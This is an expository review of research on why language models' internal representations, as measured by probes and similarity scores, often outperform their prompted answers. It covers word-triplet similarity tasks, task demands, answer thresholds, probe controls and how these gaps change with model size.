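Studdiford and colleagues computed their "representational" scores for these models from prompted answers. The answers alone don't show whether a low score means that the model arranges objects differently from people, or that it arranges them as people do but often fails to answer the question.

The alignment score correlated at 0.74 with BIG-Bench Hard, a broad set of difficult reasoning and knowledge tasks, and at 0.68 with IFEval, a test of following instructions. The two benchmarks correlated at only 0.44 with each other. These three correlations imply that the benchmarks together account for about 70% of the variance in alignment, compared with 55% for BIG-Bench Hard alone, which suggests that both sets of skills matter. Studdiford and colleagues similarly interpret the results as a sign that the task requires both broad knowledge and the ability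 to use it as instructed.

FastText's result is another reason to suspect that compliance matters. FastText scored notably high despite being tiny compared with the language models. The researchers took its similarities directly from its word vectors, so its score didn't depend on following instructions or giving a valid reply. The language models might also have scored higher if the researchers had taken their similarities from hidden states. Doing this for all 77 models would show how much of each low score comes from the answering step.

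But compliance can't explain everything. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that scores 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, matched people less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. Such a capable model could presumably name one of two objects as instructed, so its answers probably reflect a similarity structure somewhat different from people's. The difference between words and photographs may explain part of the mismatch.

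Choosing which hidden states to compare is a bigger obstacle across 77 models of different designs than in a single model. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of LLaMA3-70B to predict people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS objects. The predictions fell short of the ceiling of about 68% set by people's agreement with one another. Guessing would score 33%.

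### How "representational" came to cover answers

The wider use of "representation" comes from psychology, and researchers who apply psychological methods to language models tend to adopt the vocabulary too. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, describes a study in which Du and colleagues built a 66-dimensional "representational space" from odd-one-out answers by ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, without using either model's hidden states.

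*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier evidence that language models' conceptual structures vary with the task, whereas people's stay consistent across cultures. This suggests that a rebuilt structure doesn't reflect a stable arrangement inside the model, since a stable arrangement should yield roughly the same structure in different tasks. The large difference between forced choice and free association also suggests this, although much of that difference may come from the nearly empty free-association table.

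Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five models rate 766 Mandarin words on ten scales, such as emotion and movement. They then compared how the scales relate to one another in the people's ratings and in the models'. The match with people improved from GPT-3.5 through DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The researchers treat this order as a rough ranking by capability because the sizes of the GPT models are not public.

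The trend is based on only five models, although the statistical test used 100 comparisons, each between one model and one rater. Much of the trend may come from GPT-3.5, which did significantly worse than each of the other four. The study also includes brain recordings from a storyteller and 22 listeners, but there too the only data from the models are their ratings.

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes and slang, on 40 questions such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. They calculated a "surface-level" score by correlating the average ratings for each type of sentence, and a "representational" score by correlating the distances between sentences. GPT-4 scored 0.76 on the surface measure and 0.64 on the representational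 one. Both scores come from the same outputs, so the data can't show whether similar outputs come from different underlying representations, which the researchers conclude is possible.

They also found no consistent effect of size in three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. Each model belongs to a different generation, so this comparison can't separate any effect of size from the effects of changes in training. The two largest models are also almost the same size.

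Changing the prompt can change such a score substantially, even when the model's weights stay the same. Bollepally and colleagues compared a prompt that asked only for a rating from 1 to 10 with one that also asked for a one-sentence justification and ruled out any number outside the scale. Between the two prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's "representational" score fell from 0.49 to 0.19, while its surface score barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.30.

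## Why a valid answer can miss what the hidden states contain

In the triplet study, unparseable replies account for very little of the 36-point gap between Qwen-2.5-0.5B's representations and its answers, so most of the loss must happen as the model goes from representing the words to writing its answer.

### Four steps to a correct reply

Suppose a model's hidden states place *cat* closer to *meow* than to *rat*, as most people would. To reply "meow", the model still has to complete four steps.

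| Step | What the model has to do | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the question | Treat the prompt as a request for the word closer in meaning | Name whichever word is more common |
| Compare the options | Bring *cat*, *rat* and *meow* together and work out which pair is closer | Choose by position in the prompt |
| Carry the result forward | Move the result to the end of the prompt, where the reply begins | Leave the result at an earlier word |
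| Produce the word | Give "meow" a higher output score than "rat" | Add the same bonus to one option every time |

These are requirements of the task, not separate parts that anyone has found inside these models. A model might meet several of them in the same layers.

The cosine readout skips all four steps because Linhardt and colleagues made the comparison outside the model. A failure at any step therefore changes neither the hidden states of the isolated words nor the best-layer score.

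The prompt's word order also makes the comparison harder. The question names both targets before the anchor, so the model can't compare *rat* and *meow* with *cat* until it reaches *cat*. The full prompt, unlike the minimal one, repeats the targets after the anchor, which gives the model another chance to compare them.

### Predicting words and answering questions about them

Before the triplet study, researchers had noticed a drawback to testing models by asking them questions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what a model has learned about language. The direct way is to give the model "The archer released the" and check whether *arrow* has a higher probability than *interview*. The other is to show it the same fragment and ask which word is more likely to come next.

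They tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations. The four tasks were predicting a word, choosing between two words, judging one sentence, and choosing the better of two sentences. For each task, they compared the direct measurement with three wordings of the question.

The direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as the questions, with a few exceptions, including the GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well when choosing between two words. Hu and Levy also correlated the strength of each model's preferences under the two methods. The correlation was generally weaker for tasks less like next-word prediction and for wordings that put more text between the fragment and the answer.

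In the word tasks, both methods use the probabilities of the same words from the same output layer. The model could therefore produce the right preference, but the question disrupted it. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Levy's experiment doesn't involve hidden-state similarities, though, and the triplet task has no obvious direct version, because the probability of *meow* after *cat* measures which word tends to follow *cat*, not how close the words are in meaning. The models are also old, and worked examples, which Hu and Levy didn't give them, might have narrowed the difference.

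### When the comparison fails

A model can have the facts it needs for a comparison and still use a shortcut to choose. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked for each river's length separately. Comparing those numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than the models' direct choices did.

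To find out what drove the choices, they wrote questions in which the order of the names, the fame of each item, its association with words like "longest" and the accuracy of the model's own numbers varied independently. Order was the strongest surface cue in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct item came in the position the model preferred. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on the surface cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. Asking the models to reason step by step made their choices more consistent with their numbers.

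Lehmann and colleagues obtained the numbers by prompting, which does not reveal what the hidden states contain. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) examined the hidden states of models that take images as well as text. For each question, the model was given a marked point in one picture and had to choose which of four labelled points in a second picture matched it. These models first process each picture separately, so they can compare the two only afterwards, through attention.

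In one task, the model had to find the same part on two different objects. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 44% of the time, where chance was 25%. A probe trained on the hidden states at the position where the model answers did no better, at 43%. But a readout that compared the hidden states for the relevant regions of the two pictures scored 16 points higher than that probe. The pictures' hidden states therefore contained information about the match that never reached the answer position.

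Zhang then retrained only a small set of attention heads, the units that bring information from the first picture into the processing of the second. Retraining these heads, which hold 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. This suggests that the model's weakness was in comparing the pictures.

The region readout had an advantage over the model because Zhang specified which location to read. The cosine readout has the same advantage in the triplet task, where it gets three isolated words and a rule for comparing them. A high best-layer score shows that the hidden states contain the information needed for a good comparison, but not that the model ever makes the comparison.

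### From the comparison to the written word

Even when a model makes a comparison correctly, the result may not affect its reply. In another of Zhang's tasks, the matching shape was an exact copy of the marked one. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 41% of the time, while the probe at the answer position reached 64%. After Zhang adjusted the output scores for any preference among the four letters, the probe still did 21 points better.

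Using shapes that have names let Zhang test the two halves of the task separately. The model could usually name the marked shape, and it could always find a shape's letter when given the shape's name. If it had done one step and then the other, it would have been right about 82% of the time, but it answered the combined question correctly 63% of the time.

In multiple-choice questions, the model also has to match its chosen option to a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on two models, including Llama-3.2-3B from the triplet study, as they read four-option questions. In the middle layers, a probe could identify the winning option as soon as the model had read the last option. When the researchers shuffled the letters, this early signal still indicated the winning option's place in the list but no longer its letter. Probes could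 identify the letter only just before the model answered, so the models seem to pick an option first and match it to a letter later.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) lists a bias towards particular labels among the reasons this matching can fail. The triplet task should avoid most such errors because the model replies with the chosen word, not a letter, but it still has to retrieve and write that word.

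The last step depends on the output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. A token's output score is the product of the final hidden state and that row, added up entry by entry. For two possible words, such as *are* and *is*, the model's preference is:

score(*are*) − score(*is*) = *h* · (*w*ₐᵣₑ − *w*ᵢₛ)

Here *h* is the hidden state and each *w* is a row of the matrix. Suppose *h* is (1, 2) after a plural subject and (1, −2) after a singular one, and the difference between the rows is (1, 0). The preference is 1 in both cases, so the model favours *are* after either subject, even though a probe that reads the second number would tell singular from plural perfectly.

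He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found this kind of mismatch early in training. After 512 steps, about 0.4% of the way through, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether Pythia-6.9B had read a singular or plural subject, but the model's preference between verb forms was still at chance. In small models they trained themselves, a higher learning rate for the output matrix closed a similar gap sooner. The mismatch mostly affects early training, so it probably explains little about the finished models in the triplet study.

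A correct signal can also fade before it reaches the output. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test with pictures altered so that the number of things shown differed from the familiar number. When a model with 3 billion parameters wrongly gave the familiar number, probes had assigned the correct number a probability above 50% at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 62.5%. Later layers then favoured the familiar number. A score taken from the best layer counts such a signal in full, even if it is gone by the time the model answers.

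A one-word reply can't hold everything in the hidden states, so some loss of information is normal. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image contained a particular object. The hidden states predicted nearly every property of the scene, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention. The output scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly contained information that affected the answer. When a reply omits information that a probe can find in the hidden states, this is a problem only if the question asked for that information.

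### One probe for the right answer, another for the model's answer

The correct answer and the model's chosen answer can both be read from the same hidden state. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested this mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two of the models in the triplet study. They trained two linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, a "knowledge" probe to predict the correct option and a "prediction" probe to predict the option the model would choose.

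They tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that spread each model's answers most evenly over the options, so a preference for one letter should not explain much of the gap. The table compares the models' answers with the knowledge probe on four of the 11 tests.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B answers | Qwen-2.5-7B probe | Llama-3.1-8B answers | Llama-3.1-8B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 76.3% |
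| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| GSM8k (maths word problems) | 47.8% | 50.3% | 32.6% | 36.6% |
| MMLU STEM (science exams) | 65.2% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 54.9% |

The representation–answer gap is large for misconceptions and stereotypes but nearly absent for science exams. The same two models had no such gap on the triplets. So a model may answer as well as its hidden states allow on one kind of question but fall well short of that on another.

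The prediction probe was often more than 90% accurate, so both signals were easy to read, but they lay in different directions within the hidden state. The average angle between the two probes' directions was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and close to 90° in later ones, which is about the angle between two random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, tests with larger angles had larger gaps (rank correlation 0.98 across eight tests). In Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.62, which could be chance with so few tests.

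Park and colleagues then edited the hidden state while the model was answering. They made the smallest change that would bring the prediction probe's scores into line with the knowledge probe's:

prediction scores after the edit = α × knowledge scores before the edit

Setting α to 10 or 30 made the knowledge signal much stronger. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 58.8% to 64.1%.

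This result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. The edit copies the answer from a knowledge probe trained on correct answers into directions that influence the reply. Copying in correct answers from any other source might have helped too. The experiment shows that the prediction directions affect what the model writes, but not that the model had worked out the right answer itself.

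### A good signal with a misplaced threshold

Sometimes the correct information reaches the output scores, but the model still answers wrongly. This happened with the model that Villuri and colleagues tested on logic, which always answered YES. The model writes YES whenever its margin, the output score for YES minus the score for NO, is above zero.

Suppose that six conclusions have these margins:

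| Conclusion | Margin | Reply with threshold at 0 | Reply with threshold at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.5 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 5.0 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 4.5 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| Invalid | 3.5 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| Invalid | 3.0 | YES (wrong) | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. But every margin is above zero, so the model always writes YES and is right half the time. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4 raises its accuracy to 83% without changing any of the margins.

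The real model was similar, with an average margin 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of the test's 30 logical structures and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, though this relies on knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

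They then varied the prompt for five models, using three phrasings, four sets of answer labels and two orders for the options. This gave 120 combinations, of which 90 used labels with a natural meaning, such as YES and NO. Across these 90, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance.

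Part of this relationship is true by definition, since a threshold far outside the range of the margins always gives the same reply. It is more informative that the AUC of the margins changed much less between prompts than accuracy did. Changing the wording mostly shifted the margins up or down together without changing their order. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect, bringing the average margin almost exactly to zero and accuracy to about 81%, while the AUC barely changed.

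The correction works less well when a threshold chosen for one phrasing is used for another, and it can't help when the margins are in the wrong order. When the researchers asked for the arbitrary labels A and B, one model's margins had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that nearly every pair was ranked backwards. An inversion like this would also produce accuracy below 50%, which Qwen-2.5-0.5B has on the triplets, but nobody has checked whether that model's margins are inverted.

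In the triplet task, the options change with every question, so the closest equivalent of the margin is:

margin = score(first-named word) − score(second-named word)

If this margin is always positive, the model always names the first word. A misplaced threshold is then a strong preference for one position, so scores should change a lot when the targets swap places. Linhardt and colleagues found no large order effect in Llama-3.2-1B, which scored only 48%, so this kind of misplaced threshold can't be the main reason for its low score.

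Llama-3.2-1B might instead choose certain words more often wherever they appear, for example because they are common. That would pull accuracy towards 50% without an order effect, and no single threshold could correct it. Or the model might fail to compare the options at all. Recording both words' output scores for every triplet, in both orders, would help separate these explanations. If the scores ranked the options well after a correction for position or word frequency, the comparison must have worked. Otherwise, any of the four steps could be at fault.

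### Does a probe find knowledge or learn the task?

A probe can give correct answers for reasons unrelated to how the model produces its own answers. A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, and a probe trained on enough correct answers can combine them in ways the model never does. The probe may then have learned the task itself, using the hidden state only as a detailed description of the input.

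The BBQ results show how this could happen. On about half of those questions, the correct answer is that the text doesn't settle the question. Llama-3.1-8B chose that answer only 13% to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe can learn from its training questions that this option is often correct, which alone would raise its score. Park and colleagues also found that probes trained on one test often helped little on another, which suggests that each had learned something specific to its own test.

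A control task checks how much a probe can learn on its own. Zhang credits the idea to Hewitt and Liang (2019), as do Villuri and colleagues. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, such as shuffled copies of the correct ones. If the probe scores 80% on the real labels and 75% on the meaningless ones, most of its success comes from its own flexibility. A score of only 50% on the meaningless labels would mean the hidden states contain something related to the real ones. Besides using shuffled labels, He and colleagues trained probes on random numbers, on the prompt's tokens alone and on the hidden states of an untrained model.

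Shuffled labels don't rule out shortcuts in the questions, so researchers also test probes on new kinds of material. Villuri and colleagues always tested their probes on logical structures absent from the training data. They then removed the premises, leaving only the conclusion. A probe still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 when the premises were present. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible a conclusion sounded rather than whether it followed from the premises. Plausibility helped far less with invalid conclusions that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, where the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

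Even a probe that passes these tests may detect information that the model doesn't use. To check, a researcher has to change the information and see whether the answer changes. When Zhang removed the signal that the probe had found at the answer position, or made it two or four times stronger, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Wong and colleagues copied their probe's signal from one question into another. This had almost no effect just after the options, where the winning option was already readable, but a strong effect at the last token before the answer.

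Part of this objection doesn't apply to the cosine readout in the triplet study. The readout has no weights to train, so it can't learn the task from human answers, and choosing the best layer adds far too little to explain a score of 80%. That score must therefore come from the hidden states, although it may reflect shared spelling as well as meaning.

The cosine is no better than a probe at showing what the model uses. One test would be to take a triplet question that the model answers with "meow", shift the hidden states of *cat* towards those of *rat*, and see whether the reply changes to "rat". The test would need a comparison with random shifts of the same size, since any large enough disturbance could change the reply.

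## What changes as models get larger

In the Qwen-2.5 series, the best hidden-state score hardly changes between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, while the score for written answers rises from below chance to nearly the human level. On that task, greater size seems to improve the answers without changing the representation much, but this result covers only one model family and one task. A gap between the two scores can shrink because the answers improve, because the hidden-state score falls, or because the hidden-state score is already near 100% and can't rise much further, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show which score changed.

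### Task demands and weaker models

Developmental psychologists face a similar problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands, which also include remembering instructions and holding back a first response.

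Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, proposed that task demands hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones. The alternative was that a weak model does equally badly however researchers test it. Task demands are difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, putting a sum in a story adds a task demand, while using bigger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

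One study tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On each of four tasks, it compared a more demanding method with a less demanding one.

| Task | More demanding | Less demanding | Did the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Write the continuation | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (*p* = 0.009) |
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Not significantly |
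| Predict the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly | Yes (*p* = 0.005) |
| Spot the grammatical sentence | Ask which of two sentences is correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (*p* = 0.046) |

The *p*-values come from a test for an interaction between size and method, which checks whether the method's effect depends on the model's size. The trick questions were also unusual because larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, so they did no better than small ones to begin with.

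When the score was an accuracy *p*, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The 37-point step from 43% to 80% and the four-point step from 95% to 99% are both about 1.7 in log odds. A gap in log odds therefore doesn't shrink merely because both scores are approaching 100%.

The Pythia models were the exception, with a gap that stayed roughly flat from 1 to 12 billion parameters on the digit patterns, the trick questions and the grammar task. When asked about grammar, they were close to chance at every size. Hu and Frank suspect this is because the Pythia models were trained on less data, about 207 billion tokens compared with at least 2 trillion for most of the other families.

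Researchers tested one model, OLMo-7B, at ten stages of its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, it scored well early on with the less demanding evaluation method, and its scores with the more demanding method caught up later. The model's size stayed the same, so the gap between the two methods' scores can shrink without a larger model.

Both methods in each pair use the model's output probabilities, not its hidden states. The experiment therefore shows that performance drops more in weaker models when the question is demanding, but not how size affects the representation behind the answer.

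### Gaps in grammar, mythology and spelling

Three studies from 2026 measured gaps at different model sizes, using very different material. Chen and Jumelet (2026) repeated the grammar comparison with 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, such as "acts" and "act". Their gap is the accuracy from comparing the two sentences' probabilities minus the accuracy when the model has to choose between them by replying 1 or 2.

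The other two studies start from hidden states. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, collected the names that fill 27 mythological roles, such as sun god, in ten traditions. They gave 18 open models sentences like "[name] embodies the role of the sun god" and trained a probe to predict the tradition from the hidden states of the name. Then they asked the models directly for the name of, say, the Finnish sun god. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested spelling in a similar way in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used probes to predict properties such as a word's last letter and compared the probes with the models' own choices after three worked examples.

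| Task | Models | Gap when small | Gap when large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, seven best-resourced languages | Gemma 3 base, 1B and 27B | 0.473 | 0.070 |
| Mythological names | Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Last letter of a word | Three smallest and three largest of 16 | 0.424 | 0.013 |
| Length of a word | Same | 0.237 | 0.039 |
| Times a letter occurs | Same | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Number of different letters | Same | 0.139 | 0.148 |
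| Letter before a given letter | Same | 0.078 | 0.140 |

As models get larger, the mythology gap shrinks in all five families with several sizes, but it doesn't close in any of them. The spelling gaps change in different directions. Only the decrease for last letters remains statistically significant after correcting for 21 tests, so the increase for "letter before" may be due to chance.

### Which score moved

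In grammar, the Gemma 3 base models' answers improved more with size than their sentence probabilities did. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy averaged over all 101 languages rose from 77% to 84% when Chen and Jumelet compared sentence probabilities, and from 50% to 73% when they asked the models directly. The smallest model's answers were no better than chance, even though its sentence probabilities were usually right.

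The 100% ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain the improvement. In the seven best-resourced languages, the 27B model scores 98.6% by its probabilities, which implies about 91.6% when it is asked, a gap of 1.9 in log odds. The 1B model's gap was about 3.6 if its answers were at chance in these languages too.

For the 36 languages with the least text online, the gap in the post-trained Gemma 3 models is small at every size (0.035 at 1B and 0.047 at 27B). But even the probability comparison is not far above chance in those languages. A model with little grammatical knowledge will also have a small gap, so a small gap is encouraging only if the better of the two scores is high.

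For last letters, by contrast, the answers become almost as accurate as the probe in the largest models, where the probe is right 99% to 100% of the time. The gap between probe and answer accuracy has a correlation of −0.81 with the logarithm of model size, but measured in log odds the correlation is only −0.31, which could easily be chance. Acharya and colleagues had decided in advance to drop the claim that the gap shrinks if it failed on the log-odds scale, and they dropped it. The largest models still answer almost every question correctly, which is what a user cares about, but with accuracy this close to 100% it is impossible to tell whether they got better at using what the probe finds.

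Judging by the design, I think the mythology gap stays wide more because of the questions than because of the models.

The probe has to identify the tradition from the name, while the model has to produce the name from the tradition. Someone may recognise Ukko as Finnish and still be unable to name the Finnish sky god.

As a control, Chelombitko and colleagues made the question multiple choice. The options were the ten traditions' names for the same role, so guessing scores 10%, as it does for the probe.

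| Family | Probe | Multiple choice | Naming freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.20 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 7B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.67 | 0.12 → 0.24 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B → 14B | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.31 |
| Yi-1.5, 6B → 34B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.42 → 0.83 | 0.13 → 0.26 |
| Gemma 4, 2B → 31B | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.41 → 0.95 | 0.27 → 0.43 |

With multiple choice, the gap between the probe and the answers closes completely in Phi-4 and Yi, and in Gemma 4 the answers score 26 points higher than the probe. (A probe is only one way of reading hidden states, so a model's answers can score higher.) The gap between picking a name and recalling one remains at every size. Chelombitko and colleagues attribute it to the last stage of processing, where the model turns its hidden states into words. In support, they swapped hidden states between prompts about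 different traditions, which changed the preferred name mostly in the last quarter of the network. That experiment shows where the model settles on a name but doesn't establish that the right name was available, and some of the models may not remember it.

In their spelling tasks, Acharya and colleagues found that the distinction between looking something up and working something out does not explain which gaps close as models get larger. Finding the third letter of a word and finding the letter before *t* both seem to require only lookup, but the first has almost no gap at any size and the second has one that, if anything, grows. The "letter before" probe beat predictions from the word's length and letters alone in only eight of the 16 models, so the models may have little information about that letter to express.

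The evidence better supports a distinction between choosing an answer and producing one. When the question includes the possible answers, as in grammar and multiple-choice mythology, larger models close most of the gap. The triplet task also includes them. Counting doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because the gap persisted even though the model chose among ten digits.

### What size does to the hidden states

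Whether the representation improves with size depends on which token in the prompt is probed. Acharya and colleagues put each word in a statement, such as *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, and trained a probe on the word's hidden states. They then trained the same kind of probe on the last token of a question, such as *The last letter of the word "cat" is*, where the model is about to answer.

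In all 16 models, probes could read a word's first, last and most frequent letters at the word's own position, and model size made no reliable difference. Much of this information was already in the token embedding, the list of numbers a model looks up for each token before the first layer. At the answer position, however, probe accuracy for the last and most frequent letters rose with size, with correlations of about 0.7, and the rise came entirely from the later layers.

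For last letters, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B did worse at the answer position than at the word (26 against 31 points above what length and letters alone predict). On Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it did better at the answer position (43 against 34). The larger model may be combining information from several tokens, computing something new, or putting the same information into a form that a simple probe reads more easily, but the experiment doesn't show which.

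The word triplets fit this pattern well, since their hidden-state scores came from isolated words. A small model may already store roughly human-like word meanings, and increasing its size may mainly improve how it uses them to answer a question. A misplaced threshold can cause a wrong answer even when the signal is good, but in the spelling tasks the signal at the answer position was also weaker in small models. Nobody has yet probed the answer position in triplet prompts in the same way.

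Studies that compare whole tables of similarities have another problem, because larger models also have wider hidden states. Gröger and colleagues, whose correction for picking the best layer came up earlier, showed that width alone raises many similarity scores. Take two models that have nothing in common, and fill their hidden states with independent random numbers. For *n* items and hidden states of *d* numbers each, the linear CKA score between them comes out at roughly:

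expected CKA ≈ *d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,024 items, the number used in the main comparison, two models whose hidden states were random numbers would score about 0.50 at width 1,024 and about 0.80 at width 4,096. Real hidden states are less spread out than random numbers, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. A score based on shared nearest neighbours barely has this problem. If each of *n* items has *k* neighbours, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

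The same shuffling correction works for width. If τ is its threshold for chance and *s* is the observed score, then:

corrected score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

If the thresholds are 0.50 for a narrow pair of models and 0.80 for a wide pair, raw scores of 0.625 and 0.85 both become 0.25, and the apparent effect of size disappears.

The correction also removed most of the trend in the Procrustes score, which, like CKA, measures overall similarity between language and vision models. The score's correlation with language ability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The trend in shared nearest neighbours survived, but it doesn't extend to the distances between those neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examines this contrast by testing neighbour relations and distances separately, both locally and over the whole set. Shi and colleagues dispute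 the correction for layer choice, so the question is still open.

These comparisons are between models, not with people. Differences in hidden-state width may bias the scores from trained probes, but they don't bias choice accuracy on the triplets. A wider hidden state gives the probe more numbers to work with, which may account for some of the rise from 0.79 to 0.88 in the Llama mythology scores.

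### Size or something else

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. In the first Gemma generation, which Hu and Frank tested, the 2B model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 7B model on 6 trillion. The three Llama-2 models were all trained on 2 trillion, so their shrinking gaps are better evidence for an effect of size itself.

Family can matter more than size. These are Chen and Jumelet's scores for three base models of nearly the same size, averaged over all 101 languages:

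| Model | From sentence probabilities | When asked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 80.9% | 54.5% | 26.4 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 72.2% | 70.2% | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 79.4% | 78.2% | 1.2 |

The gap differs by about 25 points between Llama and the Qwen models, but by only 17 between the 1B and 27B Gemma 3 models. A plot of gap against size across families would therefore mostly show differences between families. Outsiders can't tell what caused these differences because the developers haven't released the training data.

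Post-training can shrink the gap between a model's scores on the probability comparison and its answers by making the probability scores worse. In Gemma 3 1B, it cut the gap from 27.8 to 13.3 points. About two thirds of that cut came from lower scores on the probability comparison and a third from better answers. The post-trained models read the sentences inside a chat format, which may explain some of the loss. Answers also don't always improve with size after post-training. The post-trained Qwen 3 8B scored 50.7% when asked, barely above guessing, while its base version scored 70.2% and the post-trained 14B model scored 72.1%.

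Acharya and colleagues studied both base and post-trained models, but the post-trained ones were exactly the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, so the effects of post-training can't be separated from those of model family. Their main finding on size is better supported, because the signal at the answer position grew at about the same rate within families as across them. Studdiford and colleagues' regression on 77 models had a similar difficulty separating the effects of parameter count and layer width.

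The effect of size also depends on the skill. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters on language skill and factual recall. The logarithm of size explained 81% of the variation in factual recall but only about half of the variation in language skill, and recall improved about twice as fast as language skill as models got larger. Qwen-2.5-0.5B scored slightly higher than Gemma-2-9B on the language tests, 0.62 to 0.61.

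The instruction-tuned versions of those two models have the lowest and highest prompted scores in the triplet study, 0.44 and 0.83. This isn't a contradiction, because the tests and scoring differ, but it does show that parameter count is a poor guide to a particular language skill. The faster growth of factual recall may also help explain why naming gods is so hard for small models.

### When larger models answer worse

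Task demands can also hurt large models' performance. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than the largest ones, with a mean difference of 28 points.

The large models also wrote longer replies, and Hakim suspected that the extra length introduced errors. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models again, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and ten for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points, which cut the small models' lead from 44.2 to 14.8 points. On the problems from two tests, one in school mathematics and one in science, the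 large models overtook the small ones. The limit didn't help on yes-or-no questions about a passage, perhaps because those questions require combining information from several sentences.

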